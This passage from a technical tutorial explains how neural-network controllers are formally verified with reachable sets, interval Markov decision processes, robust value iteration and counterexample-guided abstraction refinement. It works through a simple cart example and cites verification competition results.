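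### Step-by-step reachable sets

Reachable-set methods don't need a grid. They start with the set of initial states, compute a set that contains every possible next state, and repeat from that set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the steps computed. If a new set also fits inside the initial set, as [-0.6, 0.6] does for the cart, the system is safe forever.

Overestimates can grow because each step starts from the previous step's overestimate. Suppose the cart starts within 0.1 of the centre. Its true distance from the centre is at most 0.15 after one step, then 0.175 and 0.1875, and it never exceeds 0.2. Interval propagation turns a distance of d into 1.9d + 0.1, because it adds the ranges of 1.2x and -0.7x instead of letting the terms partly cancel. Its bounds are 0.29, 0.651 and about 1.34, so by the third step it reports a possible failure that cannot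 happen.

Linear relaxation with a slope of 0.5 gives 0.85d + 0.1. This also overestimates, but because the factor of 0.85 is below 1, the bounds level off at about 0.67 and the proof succeeds. The error stays bounded only if the computed sets shrink fast enough to offset the error each step adds.

With several variables, the shape used to enclose the set also causes errors. If the motion rotates a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has sides about 1.41 times as long. Drawing a new box after each of ten such rotations makes the sides 32 times as long, although the true set never grew. A zonotope can rotate without this loss. But its description gets longer as error terms accumulate, so tools periodically simplify it, which adds some overestimation.

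### Encoding several steps at once

Another approach puts every step into one exact problem, with a copy of the network and the environment for each step, which avoids approximating the intermediate sets. *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) does this for a network that balances a pendulum. Each step added about 1,214 constraints and 973 variables, 246 of them binary. One step took 0.06 seconds and eight steps took between 77 and 150 seconds.

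The analysis of a single step also exposed a flaw in the controller. It could let a pendulum falling to the left speed up further, although the same failure was impossible on the right. The pendulum's motion involves sines and cosines, which linear constraints cannot express, so the model uses additional networks trained to approximate them. The proofs therefore apply to the approximated motion. To extend them to the original equations, someone would have to bound the approximation error at every state and add it to the model as a disturbance.

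These encodings also show how hard different questions about the closed loop are. Deciding whether the system can be in a given set of states after a fixed number of steps is NP-complete, as it is for a network alone. When there is no step limit, Akintunde and colleagues suggest adding one step at a time until no new states appear. Any answer this gives is correct, but the procedure may never stop. The undecidability proof in their 2021 work, discussed earlier, shows that this is unavoidable in general. The proof holds even if the environment is deterministic and either the environment or the controller is purely linear.

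Akintunde and colleagues found that, in a nondeterministic environment, the difficulty of verifying a property with a step limit depends on the kind of property. Bounded safety is coNP-complete, so a violation is easy to confirm once found. The solver needs to look for only one bad path, and the encoding grows modestly with the number of steps. Properties that alternate between "on every path" and "on some path" are harder because the encoding may need a copy for every combination of outcomes. With three outcomes per step, there are 3^10, or 59,049, paths after ten steps. They proved that verifying these properties is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and that it is in coNEXPTIME, a class that allows exponential time.

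Run times depended heavily on how the problem was divided. On the frozen lake, proving that the agent avoids the holes for eight steps took 3,476 seconds as one large problem but about 10 seconds as many small ones. In the large problem, one set of bounds had to cover all three tiles where the agent might slide, and those bounds grew looser with every pass through the network.

The result was reversed for VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system made of nine small networks. For an aircraft initially descending at 19.5 feet per second, verifying ten steps took half a second as a single problem and 170 seconds when divided. Verification took much longer for descent rates close to the border between safe and unsafe, and one case exceeded the one-hour limit with both methods. The pilot in the model could choose only three evenly spaced accelerations from a continuous range, so the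 safety results don't cover the values in between.

### Network sizes and solve rates in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition tests verification tools on neural networks in isolation. Each problem consists of a network, a region of inputs, a condition on the output and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 competition had 11 teams and 24 benchmarks. That year's winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems (94 percent), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, settled 3,108.

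The largest network had 138 million parameters, and the winner settled all 18 problems about it. But that network classifies images, and its problems concern small changes to the pixels of particular pictures. A coarse model of a controller needs answers for whole cells that together cover the state space, so the control benchmarks are a better guide:

| Benchmark | Network and inputs | Settled by the winner |
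|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 300 units, 5 inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Cersyve, safety conditions over a whole bounded state space | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, 2 to 6 state variables | 12 of 12 |
| LSNC-ReLU, stability of a simplified drone | 275 parameters, 6 inputs | 80 of 80 |

ACAS Xu shows how much the tools have improved. When it was introduced in 2017, single problems took from seconds to days and some never finished, while the 2026 time limit was 116 seconds. The other two benchmarks build the environment's motion into the network being checked, so a tool made for networks on their own can check one step of the closed loop. The tools' results also differ sharply on these benchmarks. On LSNC-ReLU, two tools settled every problem, and the next best found nine counterexamples and no proofs.

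A neural network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. On a set of image classifiers that Ladner and colleagues included because they are hard to verify, the winning tool settled only 38 of 60 problems. On a traffic-sign benchmark with 45 properties, it found 36 counterexamples, and no tool proved any of the properties.

A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for neural networks in a closed loop over many steps. The category began in 2019 with three tools and five benchmarks, and in 2026 four tools worked on 12. Tools have also become faster. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) records speed-ups of up to tenfold in a year on the TORA benchmark. The problems remain small compared with the image classifiers in VNN-COMP, since every step adds error or another copy of the network.

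These tools can also have bugs. In the 2026 VNN-COMP main track, the organisers penalised NeuralSAT 94 times, nnenum 58 times and the winner once for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. The organisers can expose a false proof only if they already know the right answer or another tool finds a valid counterexample. In the long term, they aim to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

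## Computing bounds on the probability of failure

An arrow between two cells shows that a move is possible, but not how likely it is. This was enough to prove the cart safe while the disturbance stayed within 0.1, because no arrow led out of the safe stretch. Now suppose that gusts sometimes hit the cart. At each step, independently of the others, w is +0.6 with probability 0.01, and otherwise it takes any value in [-0.1, 0.1]. A gust at x = 1 moves the cart to 1.1, so the graph gains an arrow from D to "out" and the safety proof fails. A better abstraction couldn't make the proof work, because the cart really can leave the safe stretch. But an engineer can still ask how likely it is to leave within a given number of steps, such as ten.

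### Why grouping states turns a probability into an interval

At x = 0.9, a gust moves the cart to 1.05, so the probability of leaving at the next step is 0.01. At x = 0.6, a gust moves it only to 0.9, so the probability is 0. Both positions belong to D, so the abstraction assigns the move from D to "out" the interval [0, 0.01] rather than a single probability.

Samari and colleagues also describe a way to avoid intervals, which is to represent each cell by a single point. The centre of D is 0.75, and a gust takes it to 0.975, which is still safe. The other three centres are safer still, so a model built from centres gives a risk of zero. Such a model is useful only with a separate bound on its error.

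An interval Markov decision process (IMDP) builds the error into the model instead. It has finitely many states, finitely many actions, and a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the probability of each move. A distribution p over next states is allowed in state s under action a if

L(s, a, s') ≤ p(s') ≤ U(s, a, s') for every s', and the probabilities p(s') add up to 1.

When the controller is fixed, as it is for the cart, each state has only one action.

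*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives the conditions under which such a model is sound. For every concrete state in a cell, the true probabilities of landing in each cell must form a distribution the model allows for that starting cell. The unsafe cell must also lead only to itself, so that a run that has failed remains counted as a failure.

To compute the bounds, the engineer divides the possible disturbances into regions with known probabilities. For each cell and each region, the engineer then finds the reachable set, which contains every next state that the cell and the region can produce together. The bounds on the move from cell P to cell Q are:

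- lower bound: the total probability of the regions whose reachable set lies entirely inside Q;
- upper bound: the total probability of the regions whose reachable set touches Q.

If the reachable set for a region of disturbances lies inside Q, every disturbance in that region leads to Q from everywhere in P, and if the set does not overlap Q, no disturbance in the region leads to Q from anywhere in P. The total probability of the regions whose reachable sets lie inside Q is therefore a lower bound on the probability of moving from P to Q, and the total for all regions whose sets overlap Q is an upper bound. Overestimating a reachable set can only lower the lower bound and raise the upper bound, so loose bounds on a neural network widen the probability intervals but keep the model sound.

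For the cart, one region is the ordinary range [-0.1, 0.1] and the other is the gust:

| Cell | Ordinary step (0.99) | Gust (0.01) | Probability intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | [-0.6, -0.15] | [0.1, 0.35] | A [0, 0.99], B [0, 0.99], C exactly 0.01 |
| B | [-0.35, 0.1] | [0.35, 0.6] | B [0, 0.99], C [0, 1], D [0, 0.01] |
| C | [-0.1, 0.35] | [0.6, 0.85] | B [0, 0.99], C [0, 0.99], D exactly 0.01 |
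| D | [0.15, 0.6] | [0.85, 1.1] | C [0, 0.99], D [0, 1], out [0, 0.01] |

The calculation uses only the total probability of each region, so it doesn't matter how w is distributed within a region. If the disturbance has no upper limit, as with a normal distribution, one more region is needed for everything beyond some cut-off. A disturbance in that region could lead to any state, so the region's whole probability counts towards failure. With a cut-off at five standard deviations, this adds less than one in a million to the bound on the probability of failure at each step.

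### Robust value iteration

An IMDP describes many possible probability models, and a guarantee has to cover the worst of them. The usual method is to imagine an adversary who picks an allowed distribution at every step. For a fixed controller, the largest failure probability any adversary can achieve is an upper bound on the real failure probability.

Robust value iteration computes this bound by working backwards from the final time step. Let v_k(P) be the bound on the probability of failure within k steps from cell P.

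1. Set v_0 to 1 for the unsafe cell and to 0 for every other cell.
2. For each cell, list its possible successors from the highest current value to the lowest.
3. Give every successor its lower-bound probability. Hand out the remaining probability from the top of the list, filling each successor up to its upper bound before moving to the next.
4. Average the successors' values using these probabilities. The result is the cell's new value.
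5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 once for each time step.

The bound is valid by induction. If v_(k-1) is at least the true risk over k-1 steps everywhere in each successor cell, then the worst allowed average is at least the true risk over k steps.

The ordering in step 2 keeps the method fast. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (2013) explains that anyone who knew the order of the final values could pick the worst model immediately. The algorithm instead uses the order of the current estimates and updates it in every round. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a survey, notes that this inner problem has an efficient solution for IMDPs, so it needs no general optimisation software.

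Reversing the list gives a lower bound on the risk. If the engineer also chooses the actions, the algorithm repeats the calculation for every action and keeps the one with the lowest worst-case risk. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) presents a software package for this kind of calculation.

### The cart in a gust

Starting from D with one step left, the adversary gives "out" its maximum of 0.01, so v_1(D) = 0.01. With two steps left, the list is "out" with value 1, D with 0.01 and C with 0. The adversary again gives 0.01 to "out", and the remaining 0.99 all goes to D:

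v_2(D) = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199.

Every later round has the same form, v_k(D) = 0.01 + 0.99 v_(k-1)(D), which gives

v_k(D) = 1 - 0.99^k.

For ten steps, the bound is about 9.6 percent. This is the probability that at least one gust arrives, because the model lets the cart wait near the top of D until one does. The real cart can't do this, so the self-loop on D, which earlier produced a spurious counterexample, also inflates the bound.

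Splitting D at 0.8, with 0.8 itself in the lower half, removes the loop. When the cart is in the lower half, a gust moves it to at most 1, which is safe. When the cart is in the upper half, a gust always pushes it out of the safe region. An ordinary step from the upper half leads to C or the lower half, and one from the lower half leads to C.

Write t_k for the bound from the upper half and c_k for the bound from C. The lower half turns out to have the same value as C in every round, and B never has a higher one, so the recursion reduces to two lines:

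t_k = 0.01 + 0.99 c_(k-1)

c_k = 0.01 t_(k-1) + 0.99 c_(k-1)

Both values start at 0.

| Steps | D, four cells | Upper half of D, after the split | C, after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 2.97% | 1.01% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 9.56% | 1.08% | 0.089% |

Adding one cell therefore reduces the worst bound by a factor of almost nine. The lower bound for the upper half is exactly 1 percent, because a gust at the first step always causes failure there. The engineer now knows the risk from anywhere in that cell to within 0.08 percentage points.

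The bound from C is still too high, since the true worst case is about 0.011 percent. After one ordinary step, a cart that started in C is at 0.35 or below. Two gusts in a row then take it to at most 0.775 and 0.9875, just inside the safe stretch. The model does not capture this because at every step it treats a cart in C as if it could be anywhere in C, including just below 0.5.

### Verifying a network that chooses at random

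Intervals can also come from the controller. Some reinforcement learning methods train a probabilistic policy, a network that assigns a probability to each action, and the controller samples its action from these probabilities. The probabilities can be quite different for two states in the same cell, so the cell needs an interval for each action even if the environment is predictable.

In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) built IMDPs for probabilistic policies. The network gives each action a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An action's probability is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all actions. Mixed-integer linear programs can bound the scores but not softmax, which isn't linear. Bacci and Parker therefore bound each score over the cell and use those bounds to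 bound the probabilities. They compute the upper bound on an action's probability from its own highest score and the lowest scores of the other actions.

For example, suppose a network can brake or accelerate. If the score for braking lies in [1, 2] and the score for accelerating lies in [0, 1], the probability of braking lies between 0.5 and about 0.88. The true range may be narrower because both scores depend on the same state (the dependency problem).

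If any action's interval is wider than a chosen threshold, the method splits the cell. It samples 1,000 states to find a cut that separates high probabilities from low ones, but the final bounds come from the exact programs. The method then finds where each action leads, builds the IMDP step by step from the starting states, and solves it. Bacci and Parker proved that the result is an upper bound on the probability of failure from every starting state.

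They tested three trained policies, each with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units:

- A paddle has to keep a ball bouncing.
- A car has to stay behind another car that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. It starts 3 to 10 metres back, at 26 to 32 metres per second.
- A motor has to keep a pendulum close enough to upright to recover.

Cells were rectangles, octagons or more general shapes. To save time, the program could merge a new cell into an earlier one that contained it.

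| Benchmark | Steps | Cells | Merging | Model states | Failure bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, few starting states | 20 | rectangles | yes | 411 | 0 | 1 |
| Ball, many starting states | 20 | rectangles | yes | 7,796 | 63% | 30 |
| Ball, many starting states | 20 | rectangles | no | 23,337 | 0.6% | 91 |
| Ball, many starting states | 20 | octagons | yes | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons | yes | 6,394 | 7.8% | 60 |
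| Cruise control | 7 | octagons | no | 16,899 | 3.1% | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | rectangles | no | 16,695 | 5.7% | 69 |

The ball results show that such bounds can be poor estimates of the true probability of failure. With many starting states, the same policy received a bound of 63 percent with one set of cells and 0 with another. The policy had no chance of failing in those 20 steps, so the whole 63 percent came from the abstraction.

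The 3.1 percent figure for cruise control is only an upper bound, so it doesn't show whether the cars ever collide. The IMDP also yields a smaller value, but this isn't a lower bound because it may exceed the true risk. The time horizons are also short. They were typically the longest that the program could handle within three hours, most of which it spent building the model rather than solving it.

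### Tighter models on the same cells

An IMDP bounds the probability of each move separately, so it loses the connection between moves that share a cause. After the split, a gust from C can land in either half of D, so each half has an upper bound of 0.01. The IMDP allows a distribution that gives 0.01 to both halves, for a 2 percent chance of landing in D, although a gust has only a 1 percent chance of occurring. In general this mistake changes the answer, but here it doesn't, because the lower half of D has the same value as C.

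Gracia and Lahijanian illustrate the problem with a two-dimensional linear system. They divide the disturbance into five regions, each with probability 1/5. From cell 1, region 1 leads to cell 1 or 2, region 2 leads to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to region 5, which leads to cell 5 or 6. No reachable set fits inside a single cell, so every lower bound is 0. The upper bounds are 1/5 for cells 1 and 6, which only one region can lead to, and 2/5 for the other four.

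These intervals allow the distribution

(1/5, 2/5, 2/5, 0, 0, 0).

The real system can't produce it, because region 5 occurs with probability 1/5 and always leads to cell 5 or 6. If the goal lies in those cells, the IMDP gives a lower bound of 0 on the probability of reaching the goal at the next step.

One fix is to add bounds on groups of cells. Grouping the cells into the pairs 1-2, 3-4 and 5-6 rules out this distribution, but still allows (0, 2/5, 2/5, 0, 0, 1/5), even though region 4 always leads to cell 4 or 5. Multi-interval models let the groups overlap, which rules out both distributions, but they require solving a linear program for every cell and action in every round.

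Set-valued models take a simpler route. They keep each disturbance region's exact probability and attach it to the set of cells that the region can reach. The adversary chooses only where in that set the system lands. For a failure probability, one round is

v_k(P) = the sum, over regions c, of (probability of c) × (highest v_(k-1) among the cells that c can reach from P).

The cart's two-line recursion already has this form. It only requires finding the highest value in each set, without sorting or solving a linear program.

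Gracia and Lahijanian proved that, for the same cells and disturbance regions, a set-valued model allows only distributions that the IMDP also allows. The set-valued model's final bounds are therefore never looser than the IMDP's, and they are often tighter. The same is true compared with multi-interval models, however the engineer chooses the groups.

They measured the difference on two simple steering models called unicycles, where the program chose the actions, and on a heating problem with a fixed controller. The gap below is the average difference between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success.

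| Benchmark | Cells | Gap: IMDP | Gap: set-valued | Solving time in minutes: IMDP, set-valued | Memory in GB: IMDP, set-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, 2 variables | 5,626 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 16.9, 4.5 | 0.58, 0.21 |
| Unicycle, 3 variables | 27,001 | 0.497 | 0.260 | 6.8, 24.4 | 0.55, 0.96 |
| Heating, 4 rooms | 20,737 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 1.1, 6.8 | 0.20, 0.54 |

With two variables, the set-valued model was better on every measure. With more variables, each disturbance region touched more cells and the sets overlapped more, so the tighter bounds took more time and memory. The multi-interval model was much slower. It took 110 minutes to solve the heating problem, where it left a gap of 0.102, and it exceeded the six-hour limit on the larger unicycle problem.

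Even the tighter bounds can be far from the true probability. On the three-variable unicycle, the set-valued model guaranteed an average success probability of 0.71 over 100 starting cells and the IMDP guaranteed 0.48, while simulations of the same controller succeeded 91 percent of the time.

Smaller cells don't always close such gaps. Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) proved in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* that the bounds from set-valued models converge to the true optimal probability as the cells and disturbance regions shrink. IMDPs built from reachable sets have no such guarantee, and a finer grid can make their bounds worse. The convergence theorem assumes that the next state has a bounded probability density. It doesn't cover the cart, because a gust of exactly 0.6 concentrates probability on a single point.

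### Learning on a finite model that nobody builds

All of these methods need the equations of motion. *Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Lavaei, Somenzi and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that doesn't. It trains a controller on a finite abstraction without computing the abstraction's transition probabilities. The learning algorithm is given only the representative point of the current cell, so it works as if the system had finitely many states. It receives a reward when a run completes the task.

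The guarantee comes from a bound on the error of representative points. For any one policy, the probability of success in the finite model differs from the real one by at most

ε = T × δ × H × L,

where T is the number of steps, δ is the cell size, H limits how fast the transition probabilities change with the state, and L is the size of the region that the task covers. The best policy for the finite model is then at most 2ε worse than the best possible policy. Standard learning algorithms for finite models, such as Q-learning, eventually converge to that policy, so they inherit the guarantee.

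The calculation still requires a known upper limit on H. No such limit exists for the gust, because the chance of leaving jumps from 0 to 0.01 as x passes 0.8. H is finite for the smooth bell-curve disturbance with standard deviation 0.2, but reducing ε to one percentage point over ten steps would take thousands of cells for a cart with one state variable.

Lavaei and colleagues tested Q-learning on keeping a room between 19 and 21 degrees for ten steps. With cells of 0.01 degrees and a million training runs, the learned value was 0.970, compared with 0.975 for the best policy in the finite model. But ε was about 0.25, so the theory guaranteed only that the best achievable probability for the real system was between 0.73 and 1. With cells of 0.05 degrees, ε exceeded 1, so the bound gave no information. In a traffic-light problem, where the motion was noisier and depended less on the current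 state, cells of 0.01 gave an ε of 0.016.

Small cells improve the theoretical bound but make learning slower, because there are more values to learn. The learned values are only estimates. With cells of 0.1 degrees, Q-learning gave a value of 0.978 for the room, which is higher than the best value any policy can achieve in that finite model. The guarantee applies to the policy the algorithm converges to, not to the policy it has after a million runs.

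The method saves memory. A temperature grid with 200 cells and ten actions needs 400,000 transition probabilities, whereas Q-learning stores 2,000 values for each time step. For a car with seven state variables, even storing the Q-learning values took too much memory, so Lavaei and colleagues trained a neural network to swerve around an obstacle. Networks of this kind have no convergence guarantee, so the evidence that the controller works is 100 simulated runs, which don't formally verify it.

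### Properties with no time limit

The methods so far bound the probability of a single event, such as leaving the safe stretch or reaching a goal. Other properties depend on what happened earlier. An automaton, a small finite-state machine, takes as input the facts true at each step and tracks how much of the task is done. Pairing every cell with every automaton state gives a larger IMDP, in which completing the task means reaching a particular set of states.

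For tasks with a time limit, robust value iteration then works as before. Tasks such as "visit both offices again and again" are harder, because no finite run completes them. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difficulty depends on whether the intervals contain zero. It calls an IMDP stable if every move is either impossible or has a lower bound above zero. Some definitions, including the one in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, allow only stable IMDPs. The four-cell cart model is unstable, because its move from D to "out" has the interval [0, 0.01].

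In a stable IMDP, the adversary can change how likely a move is but can't remove it. If the system gets infinitely many chances to make a possible move, it will eventually make it with probability 1. The solver can therefore ignore the exact probabilities at first and find the states from which the task succeeds with probability 1. It then computes the worst-case probability of reaching those states.

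This shortcut fails for unstable models, where the adversary can switch moves off. Bahmani and colleagues give an example in which the controller can complete its task with probability 2/3, but can guarantee only a probability of 1/3 of reaching a state where success is certain. Unstable models need game-solving methods and a more restricted kind of automaton. Even deciding whether the best achievable probability is exactly 0 or 1 can take time exponential in the size of the automaton and the model.

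For stable models, they built two solvers. One is a form of value iteration that raises a lower estimate and reduces an upper one until the two meet. The upper estimate can get stuck. In one of their examples, it stays at 1 while the lower estimate settles at 0.1. To prevent this, they multiply the upper estimate by a factor slightly below 1 in each round. The final answer never exceeds the true probability, and a factor closer to 1 brings it as near as the engineer wants.

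The other solver is exact. It fixes the adversary's choices, finds the best controller against them, updates the choices, and repeats. Earlier methods fixed the controller and searched for the adversary's best response, which can require checking every corner of the set of allowed distributions. That set can have 2,772 corners even with only 11 possible successors.

Bahmani and colleagues ran both solvers on models of a drone and a spacecraft, with up to 7,200 states and 14.9 million transitions. Total run times were similar, although the exact solver needed fewer rounds. On one model with 1,600 states, it converged after about five. Simple reachability tasks were quick, while one of the slowest tasks required the system to reach its goal region, stay there forever and never deadlock. The solvers also had to choose the actions in these tests, which is harder than checking a fixed controller.

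## What to do when the result is inconclusive

Checking a property on an abstraction has three possible outcomes:

- Proved: the abstraction contains no violation, so the original model contains none either.
- Refuted: the tool has found a starting state and a sequence of disturbances for which the original model violates the property. Anyone can confirm this by simulating that one run.
- Unknown: the abstraction contains a violation, but nobody has matched it to a run of the original model. Running out of time or memory also counts as unknown.

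An unknown result is not evidence that the property holds or that it fails. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) applied the verification tool Verisig 2.0 to two controllers that had to steer a small nonlinear system called B2 into a target region. The tool returned "unknown" for both, and simulation then found runs that missed the target. By contrast, in *Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the model checker reported a violation for a pendulum, but the paper attributes the violation to the over-approximation.

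### One, two and four cells

In the cart example, using more cells can turn an unknown result into a proof. Suppose an engineer bounds 1.2x, u(x) and w separately and adds the three ranges. The table covers the rightmost cell, and the leftmost cell mirrors it.

| Number of cells | Rightmost cell | 1.2x | u(x) | Next position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [-1, 1] | [-1.2, 1.2] | [-0.7, 0.7] | [-2, 2] | unknown |
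| 2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1.2] | [-0.7, 0] | [-0.8, 1.3] | unknown |
| 4 | [0.5, 1] | [0.6, 1.2] | [-0.7, -0.35] | [-0.2, 0.95] | proved |

With two cells, the dependency problem still mixes values from positions up to 1 apart, which gives the bound of 1.3. With four cells, the positions are at most 0.5 apart, so the bound falls to 0.95. The inner cell [0, 0.5] leads to [-0.45, 0.7]. No cell therefore leads out of the safe stretch, so the cart is safe forever.

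If the rightmost cell has width h, its upper bound is 0.6 + 0.7h, which is below 1 when h is less than about 0.57. Unequal cells can therefore keep every bound below 1 with one fewer cell than equal cells need. For example, the cells [-1, -0.45], [-0.45, 0.45] and [0.45, 1] give bounds of at most 0.985.

### The refinement loop

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, automated the choice of where to split. The loop works as follows:

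1. Run the model checker on the abstraction. If it finds no violation, report "proved".
2. Otherwise, replay the counterexample on the original model. Begin with the starting states in the path's first cell, compute where they can move, keep only those that land in the next cell, and continue along the path.
3. If any states remain at the end, report "refuted" and output one of the runs.
4. If none remain, find the first step at which the set became empty.
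5. Split the cell before that step, separating the states that the replay reached from those that can make the next move.
6. Redraw the arrows for the new cells and go back to step 1.

The earlier property, that every run of the cart eventually enters B or C, had the counterexample D, D, D, and so on. The replay starts with all of D, which is [0.5, 1]. One step leads to [0.15, 0.6], of which only [0.5, 0.6] is inside D. The next step leads from there to [0.15, 0.4], which is entirely outside D, so the path fails at its second move. Only positions from 0.8 upwards can stay in D for another step, and the replay reached only [0.5, 0.6]. Splitting D anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8 separates these two groups and removes the loop.

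A neural network adds another way for the replay to fail, because a move may be physically possible but not one the network would choose. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) addresses this for networks that choose from a list of actions. The program first ignores the network and uses a solver to look for any run that follows the path. If it finds one, it evaluates the network at each state of that run. If the network selects the required action every time, the violation is real. If the network selects a different action at some state, the program cuts that state's cell to separate it from a state where the network does select the required action. The cell must contain such a state, because the arrow would not exist without one.

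It then traces each new cut back along the path, so that the abstraction also distinguishes earlier states by which side of the cut they lead to. On the cart, if x is at most 0.8, the next position is certain to be at most 0.5, so tracing the cut at 0.5 back one step gives a cut at 0.8.

The experiments covered 27 combinations of planning problem and network, including block stacking and sliding-tile puzzles, with a limit of 12 hours each. The loop proved 14 networks safe, refuted 6 and timed out on 7. The general-purpose model checker nuXmv refuted the same 6 but proved none safe. Larger networks took much longer. On one problem with four blocks, the proof took six minutes with 16 units per layer and seven hours with 64. Searching first through the cells that looked closest to an unsafe state cut one refutation from eight hours to under three minutes.

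When the property is a limit on the probability of failure, a single path is rarely probable enough to exceed it. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) therefore uses a set of paths as the counterexample, adding the most probable ones first. In the example of the cart with gusts, four cells and a limit of 5 percent over ten steps, the abstraction allows a gust to push the cart straight out of D with a probability of 1 percent, after one ordinary step in D with a probability of 0.99 percent, and so on. The first six such paths add up to 5.9 percent, which exceeds the limit. But only the immediate exit is real, because after an ordinary step the cart is at 0.6 or below and a gust takes it no further than 0.9. The paths outside the set add at most 3.7 percent, so the total cannot exceed 4.7 percent and the counterexample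 is spurious. A set of real paths can also be spurious if the paths need different starting states.

### When the loop does not end

If the original model has finitely many states, the loop always ends, because each round separates states that used to share a cell. With continuous states, the cells can keep shrinking forever. Suppose the engineer wants to prove that the cart is at 0.6 or below after one step. This is true, but the separate bounds give an upper limit of 0.6 + 0.7h, where h is the cell width, and this is above 0.6 for every positive h. Repeated halving gives limits of 0.95, 0.775, 0.6875 and so on, but never a proof. Halving soon proves the original safety property, because that property has a margin of 0.4.

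No choice of splits avoids the problem in general. *Abstraction-Based Training and Verification of Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Zhang, 2022) notes that reachability is undecidable for most nonlinear systems. In practice, engineers set a limit on time or on the number of cells and report "unknown" when they reach it.

### Splitting cells or tightening bounds

Some spurious counterexamples contain an arrow that no original state can follow, such as the one from [0, 1] to "out". The engineer can remove that arrow with smaller cells or with tighter bounds on the network, such as the linear bounds that proved the cart safe with a single cell. Other spurious counterexamples, such as the loop in D, consist of real moves that no single run can make in sequence. Tighter bounds cannot remove these, so the engineer has to split the cell.

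Tightening the bounds takes more computation per cell. Splitting adds cells, and if every direction is halved, their number grows exponentially with the number of variables. A check that takes little computation can decide between the two: use an exact solver to look for any real move between the cells joined by the arrow where the replay failed. If there is none, tighter bounds may be enough, but if there is one, only a split will help.

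### Where to split

The simplest rule is to halve every cell in every direction, but this puts most of the new cells in places that were already precise enough. *Trainify* halves only the failing cells, and only along variables that appear in the property. For a car that must reach a certain position on a hill, it halves the position range but not the velocity range. This produces two new cells instead of four, although velocity may determine whether the car gets up the hill.

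In a probabilistic model, it is natural to split cells with wide probability intervals, as Bacci and Parker do. But width alone can be misleading. In the four-cell model of the cart with gusts, C and D both have intervals as wide as [0, 0.99]. An ordinary step from C leads to B or C, which have the same failure bound, so narrowing those intervals would change nothing. An ordinary step from D leads to C or D, whose ten-step bounds are about 0.4 and 9.6 percent, so splitting D is much more useful.

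When a network chooses from a list, a cell where it makes several different choices needs arrows for all of them, so it helps to cut the cell where the choice changes. Vinzent and colleagues approximate this boundary with cuts parallel to the axes, though a slanted boundary can require many cuts. They also tried a cruder rule that isolates the single state where the replay failed. It was faster on 11 problems, mostly easy ones, but solved three fewer overall.

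### Signs that refinement is not working

One warning sign is that the bound barely changes as the cell count rises. Suppose the cart's disturbance could be as large as 0.6. The bound for the rightmost cell is then 1.1 + 0.7h, so repeatedly halving h from 0.5 gives 1.45, 1.275, 1.1875 and so on, approaching 1.1. A bound that settles on the wrong side of the limit may indicate a real violation, as it does here, because a cart at x = 1 with w = 0.6 moves to 1.1. Before adding more cells, it is worth searching for such a run by simulation. If none turns up, the error may come from something smaller cells do not fix, as with the IMDP bounds that can get worse on a finer grid.

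The unknown cells may also gather at the safety boundary. With the same large disturbance, a cart that starts to the right of the centre is certain to be safe after one step only if x is at most 0.8. The separate bounds can prove this for a cell only if its right end is at most 0.8 - 1.4h. With cells 0.1 wide, [0.6, 0.8] remains unknown, and with cells 0.01 wide, [0.78, 0.8] does. The unknown strip gets thinner but always contains two cells. With more variables, the strip follows a curve or surface, so the number of unknown cells grows with each round. The engineer can stop there and claim the property only for the starting cells already proved. If the controller has to work near the boundary, it may be easier to change it.

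### Training the controller on cells

In *Learning on Abstract Domains*, Jin and colleagues train the network on cells from the start. The network receives the lower and upper ends of the cell's position and velocity ranges instead of exact values, so it gives the same action for every state in the cell, and running it once finds that action. The controller is therefore finite by construction, and only the environment's motion still needs bounds, whatever the network's size.

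A cart controller of this kind needs only two cells. If its action is -0.5 throughout [0, 1], the next position lies in [-0.6, 0.8], and an action of 0.5 on the other side gives the mirror image. The proof is easier, but the control is rougher. The controller pushes a cart at the centre about 0.5 to one side, while the original network would keep it within 0.1 of the centre.

Smaller cells reduce this loss. Jin and colleagues found that smaller cells improved reward on Mountain Car and pole balancing, though cell size barely affected reward on a pendulum. With small enough cells, the final rewards were comparable to those from ordinary training.

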